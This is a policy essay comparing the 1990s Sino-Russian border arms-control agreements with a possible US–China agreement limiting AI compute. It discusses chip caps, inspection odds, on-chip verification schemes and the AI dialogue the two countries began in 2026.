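The United States and China could borrow much from the border system if they wanted to limit AI together. They would have to agree on what to limit, exchange figures on it and let inspectors check the figures. They are far from doing this. The stated purpose of the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

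The table pairs the main provisions of the border agreements with their nearest counterparts in AI. The last column gives what is probably the most serious problem with each.

| Border provision | Possible AI counterpart | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings on troops and weapons | Equal limits on computing power or on the size of a training run | The United States has far more computing power, so equal limits would cost the two sides very different amounts |
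| Countable objects, such as tanks | AI chips and data centres | Customers can use chips from abroad, and better software gets more out of the same chip |
| A 100-kilometre zone without nuclear forces or most of China's army | Civilian data centres above a certain size | An exempt site can do the forbidden work, and distance gives no protection |
| Confidential data exchange | A secret list of large data centres, their chips and their training runs | Private companies own many of the sites and would have to trust a rival government |
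| Eight inspections a year | A few visits a year to declared data centres | A training run may end before anyone visits, and inspectors cannot see what a chip is computing |
| Joint Control Group | A permanent group of officials and engineers | The present dialogue is part of the trade talks |
| Data exchange agreed in 1996, ceilings in 1997 | Incident reports and shared testing methods first, limits later | The technology may change too much while the talks go on |

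### Chips in place of tanks

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. The chips carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Negotiators could therefore cap the number of operations in a single training run or the number of chips a country may have.

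Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, track chips and verify their use. It would also ban research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

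Chips are reasonable to count because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings with heavy cooling equipment and a strong power supply. It is harder to tell who is using a chip than who is using a tank, because a chip's owner can rent it to a customer on another continent. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that counted only chips on Chinese and American soil would miss this computing power.

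A cap on computing would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A cap that blocked a dangerous model one year might allow it two years later, whereas the ceiling of 3,900 tanks means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1997. The parties would have to negotiate a lower cap regularly.

Reductions would be harder to verify as well. Under the 1997 agreement, workers could scrap a tank by sawing its hull in two while inspectors watched. Chips could be destroyed the same way, but a trained model is a file, and its owner can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. An agreement would therefore have to prevent the training or control the use of the model afterwards.

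### Equal limits between unequal sides

Equal ceilings were acceptable on the border partly because the Russian and Chinese armies were roughly equal overall. In AI, the United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. This five-to-one ratio is a rough guide because the data are from early 2025 and cover only a minority of the world's machines.

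US policy is to preserve the gap in computing power. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, the second-tier chip of the American company Nvidia. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the restrictions and gave no measurement to support his estimate.

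Suppose that the United States has five million advanced chips and China has one million of the same quality. The effect of an equal ceiling would depend entirely on its level:

| Ceiling for each side | The United States must remove | China may add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips | 4 million | None |
| 3 million chips | 2 million | 2 million |
| 5 million chips | None | 4 million |

The border agreement had a similar imbalance, since Russia had to make cuts in the east and China declared no tanks there. But the expected Russian cut was about 15 per cent, and Russia was shrinking its army anyway. Under the lowest ceiling in the table, the United States would have to give up 80 per cent of its chips while its companies are trying to buy more. The highest ceiling would let China increase its stock of chips fivefold and give the United States nothing in return. A freeze at present levels would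 avoid both outcomes but make China's disadvantage permanent. In a November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office promised to work to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", so Beijing would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that added one.

A cap on the size of a single training run would still favor the side with more chips, though it looks fairer because companies in both countries can train large models. That side could train several permitted models at once, run many more copies of them, and recover faster if the agreement collapsed. If a forbidden model needed five months on all of China's chips, the United States could train it in one month, assuming developers could use every chip efficiently.

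American negotiators would have the opposite worry. With a lead of only seven months, the United States could lose its advantage if it kept to the cap while a Chinese company secretly trained one larger model. The parties would therefore need much more reliable verification than the border agreements required, since a hundred hidden tanks would not have decided a war on the former Soviet border.

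The United States fears being overtaken because China's models are nearly as good as its own, while China fears being locked into its disadvantage in chips or falling further behind. Equal limits would be easier to accept if the two countries were close in both models and chips.

The border states dealt with their own imbalance by publishing equal ceilings and adding unequal promises in a confidential memorandum. The United States and China could likewise publish an equal cap on training runs, and the United States could privately promise to sell China better chips. But when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This leaves American negotiators without the concession China probably wants most.

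### A zone that distance does not protect

China could keep most of its forces outside the 100-kilometre zone without making the border limits meaningless, because those forces would need time to reach the border.

An AI zone would have to be a legal category, such as civilian data centres with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Both governments would almost certainly insist on exempting military and intelligence sites. But a model trained at an exempt site is just as capable as one trained at a declared site, and its owner can send it anywhere within minutes. A company could also keep each of its sites below the threshold. Ten sites with 9,000 chips each would hold 90,000 chips that nobody had to report, and the company could still train one model across them, though this is harder than training at a single site.

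The rules for Russia's two special areas, at Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, suggest a partial remedy. Chinese officers may not inspect the forces there, but those forces apparently still count towards the ceilings. Each side could report the total number of chips at its secret sites without admitting visitors. The other side could then compare that total with what it knew about chip production and sales, though it would still not know what the chips were being used for.

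An AI agreement also could not simply exclude the most sensitive assets from inspection, as the border agreements did. China could open its barracks and keep its nuclear missiles secret because they were in different places. In a large data centre, the most valuable secrets, including model weights and training methods, are on the same machines that inspectors would need to check. Anyone who stole them could save years of work.

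### Secret figures and private owners

The border armies owned everything they declared. Under an AI agreement, a government would have to collect the figures from private companies and give them to the government of those companies' main foreign competitors. A list of chips and training runs would reveal how much a company had invested and roughly when its next model would be ready.

The list might also help an attacker. Openness hurts the weaker side, according to reasoning that Bedeski found common in China, and China would be revealing exactly how few advanced chips it had. The United States would be giving a rival the coordinates of its most important computers, although satellites can already find most buildings large enough to hold them.

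A secrecy rule like the one in the border agreements would address some of these concerns. It would be harder to maintain in the United States than on the border, because companies answer to shareholders and Congress would want evidence that China was complying. If American officials could never publish what inspectors found, they would have to ask Americans for a great deal of trust.

Private ownership need not rule out inspections. China says it has received more inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other member, most of them at civilian sites, and chemical companies also have trade secrets. But inspectors under an AI agreement would need to examine a company's main product, not just check that a banned one is absent.

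Shavit (2023) tries to solve this problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for verifying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.) The design has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps enough records of the training run to prove how it produced those weights.
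- Governments monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

Monitoring software in the chips could tell inspectors more than a visit, which would show them only rows of cabinets, and the developer would not have to reveal its model or training data. But both governments would have to trust the software. China would have good reason to suspect that a monitoring program in an American chip did more than the agreement allowed, and the United States would have similar reason to distrust one in a Chinese chip.

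### Four inspections among 60 data centres

The border agreement allows each side four inspections a year. Suppose an AI agreement had the same quota, and one country had declared 60 data centres, one of which was breaking the rules. If inspectors chose four different sites at random, their chance of visiting that one in a given year would be 4 in 60, or 6.7 per cent.

They would miss it with a probability of 56 in 60 each year, or about 93.3 per cent. The probability of missing it five years in a row is 0.933 multiplied by itself five times, which is about 0.71. Over five years, they therefore have about a 29 per cent chance of going to the right place at least once. The result changes with the assumptions:

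| Assumptions | Chance in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One violating site, four visits a year | 6.7% | 29% |
| The same, but inspectors never return to a site | 6.7% | 33% |
| One violating site, and a visit exposes it only half the time | 3.3% | 16% |
| Three violating sites, four visits a year | 19% | 65% |
| One violating site, 12 visits a year | 20% | 67% |

Even these figures are too favourable to the inspectors, because they assume that the violation lasts all year. An illegal tank depot may stay in place for years, but a training run may last only three months. With one visit per quarter, the chance that inspectors visit the right site during the run is 1 in 60. The company could also switch to harmless work if it had the ten days' notice that hosts get on the border. An AI agreement would therefore depend on records that survive the run, like the snapshots in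 Shavit's design, so that a later visit could still uncover the violation.

Even under a small quota, a 29 per cent chance of exposure may deter a government from cheating if exposure would end an agreement it values. Inspectors can also do better than random selection by choosing sites where the declared number of chips does not match the electricity consumption. But four visits a year would be a weak basis for an agreement under which one violation could change the balance between the two sides.

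### Sites that nobody declares

Random visits to declared data centres cannot find an undeclared one. Satellites help fill this gap on the border, and they would also help with AI, because a large data centre takes many months to build, needs a substation and gives off a lot of heat. A government could also use sales records to look for missing chips, or hear about a secret project from someone who worked on it.

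*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines a wider set of methods and concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to check AI work involving thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a government evaded one of these checks, another might still reveal the violation, as with the checks on the border.

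In 1997 the border states could copy procedures that European inspectors had been using for years. Most of the AI methods are much less mature. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies either do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Methods that rely on people would also work better in some countries than in others, since an engineer in China who reported a secret data centre to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk.

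China's efforts to make its own chips are a further difficulty. The United States knows roughly how many American chips it has licensed for sale to China, but it has no such records for Chinese chips. If Chinese chips become the majority, the United States would need access to the factories that make them or to the factories' books. However, factories for advanced chips are few, large and almost impossible to hide.

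The border system's inspections on request, which can reach undeclared sites, might suit an AI agreement better than its routine inspection quota. A company could remove its chips during the two weeks or more that the procedure takes, but the building, cooling equipment and power lines would remain.

### An agreement without a shared border

China could present the 1996 and 1997 agreements as an arrangement among neighbours. That would be harder with an AI agreement, because data centres do not lie along a shared border and the most important other party is the United States, whose alliances China has criticised for decades.

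The November 2025 white paper calls for the United Nations to play a "pivotal role" in setting rules for AI, outer space and cyberspace, with all countries taking part and developing countries having a stronger voice. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by groups of countries. For military AI, it calls for an international mechanism open to everyone and for weapons to stay under human control. A year later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in this field.

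The US government objects to the forum China prefers. President Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A UN agreement would also need the consent of many states that have no large data centres, although its success would depend mostly on two states that have them.

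An Asian framework would fit China's habits better. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation already have an agreement and an expert group on information security, and they could add a data exchange on AI. Such an exchange would be easy to agree on but would achieve little, because it would leave out all the American companies. China would also gain almost nothing from inspecting data centres in Kyrgyzstan, whereas the border agreements let it check the number of Russian tanks near its border.

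The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes both China and the United States, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI on the sidelines of its summit in November 2026. It also includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its membership would be useful for tracking them. But China refuses to treat Taiwan as a state and would probably not let its government join an arms control agreement. APEC is also an economic forum with no experience of inspections.

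That leaves a bilateral frame, which the two governments have chosen. China agreed to it less than a year after the white paper appeared, so its preference for the United Nations is evidently not a condition for talking. That preference may still affect how China presents a result. The two governments could describe a bilateral agreement as a step towards UN rules, or as part of the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that Xi promotes. At their meeting on 19 November, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for that relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

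China has accepted chemical weapons inspections by a global organisation, which suggests that regional framing helps but is not essential. But it has never accepted a bilateral inspection system with the United States.

### The dialogue since September 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two sides had held their first talks on AI, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them.

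The U.S. and Chinese governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI", and the next exchange is promised "by" November in the American text rather than "in" November.

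Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He warned against illusions about the differences between them.

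Six days later the US Commerce Department issued its new rules on renting chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control.

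The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim, that both presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a "major" operation and decide how much a human must do. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within five seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if the limits stayed vague.

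The understanding resembles the 1994 pledge by Russia and China to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, which was just as hard to check but at least appeared in a joint document. That pledge did not harm the talks on border forces, which produced two detailed agreements within three years, so a weak promise on military AI need not prevent more detailed agreements later.

The incident channel is closer to the border agreements' procedure for asking questions, but neither official text about the channel sets a deadline or defines an incident. Even the two days the border procedure allows in an emergency could be far too long if an AI system were breaking into computers in the other country.

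The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks closer to verifiable obligations, since a government can ask to see the results of a required test.

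### A joint body and the order of steps

Preparations for the November round took place within the trade consultations. In October, a journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred him to the department in charge. The Joint Control Group, by contrast, deals only with the border agreements, and it has outlasted changes of president, a pandemic and several trade disputes.

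The trade framework gives the AI talks regular access to two powerful officials, but it also exposes the talks to every quarrel over tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts interviewed by the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing political situation in Washington could strain relations. A separate technical group could keep working during such a dispute. It could also settle questions that ministers have no time for, such as how many older chips equal one new chip.

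The United States and China have so far followed an order similar to that on the border, where ceilings and inspections came last. They have started with incident reports and testing practices, which require neither side to give anything up. They could next exchange figures on their largest data centres and leave limits until later.

The main difficulty is that AI changes quickly while agreements take years to negotiate. The border talks took more than seven years, but categories such as tanks still made sense at the end. If talks on AI had taken as long and finished in November 2026, they would have started in mid-2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often drifted off topic. Nobody then could have chosen sensible limits for the systems of 2026. An AI agreement would need categories that a joint body can revise quickly, but governments rarely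 give such bodies much power. The Joint Control Group, for example, may adjust how the parties scrap their weapons, but there is no sign that it can change the ceilings.

### Was too little at stake on the border?

A sceptic could accept what the border states achieved and still doubt that it is much of a guide to AI. The agreements required only modest cuts and neither Russia nor China wanted a war, so both accepted inspections. AI is different because both governments regard it as a source of future wealth and military power. Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a view that would make the American government reluctant to limit that lead.

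Supporters of an AI agreement can reply that the stakes were substantial when the border talks began in 1989, because hundreds of thousands of troops still faced each other and China and the Soviet Union had fought within living memory. The negotiators lowered the stakes by choosing a narrow zone, leaving out nuclear forces and keeping the figures secret. AI negotiators could do the same by starting with subjects on which secrecy brings little advantage. Neither government gains much if the other's model escapes its developers' control, or if terrorists use a model to design a biological weapon.

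This reply is persuasive for incident reports, common safety tests and perhaps a rule on human control of nuclear weapons. It is much less persuasive for limits on computing power, which is central to the competition. Nobody has found an equivalent of the 100-kilometre zone that would let countries accept such limits without giving up much.

Verification is still possible when the stakes are high. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their missile sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. But both already had large arsenals and decades of experience with arms control, and they were scrapping weapons they could do without. China has never let Russia or anyone else inspect forces it considers vital. An AI agreement with serious limits would require China to allow such inspections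 and the United States to give up part of a lead it is still trying to extend.
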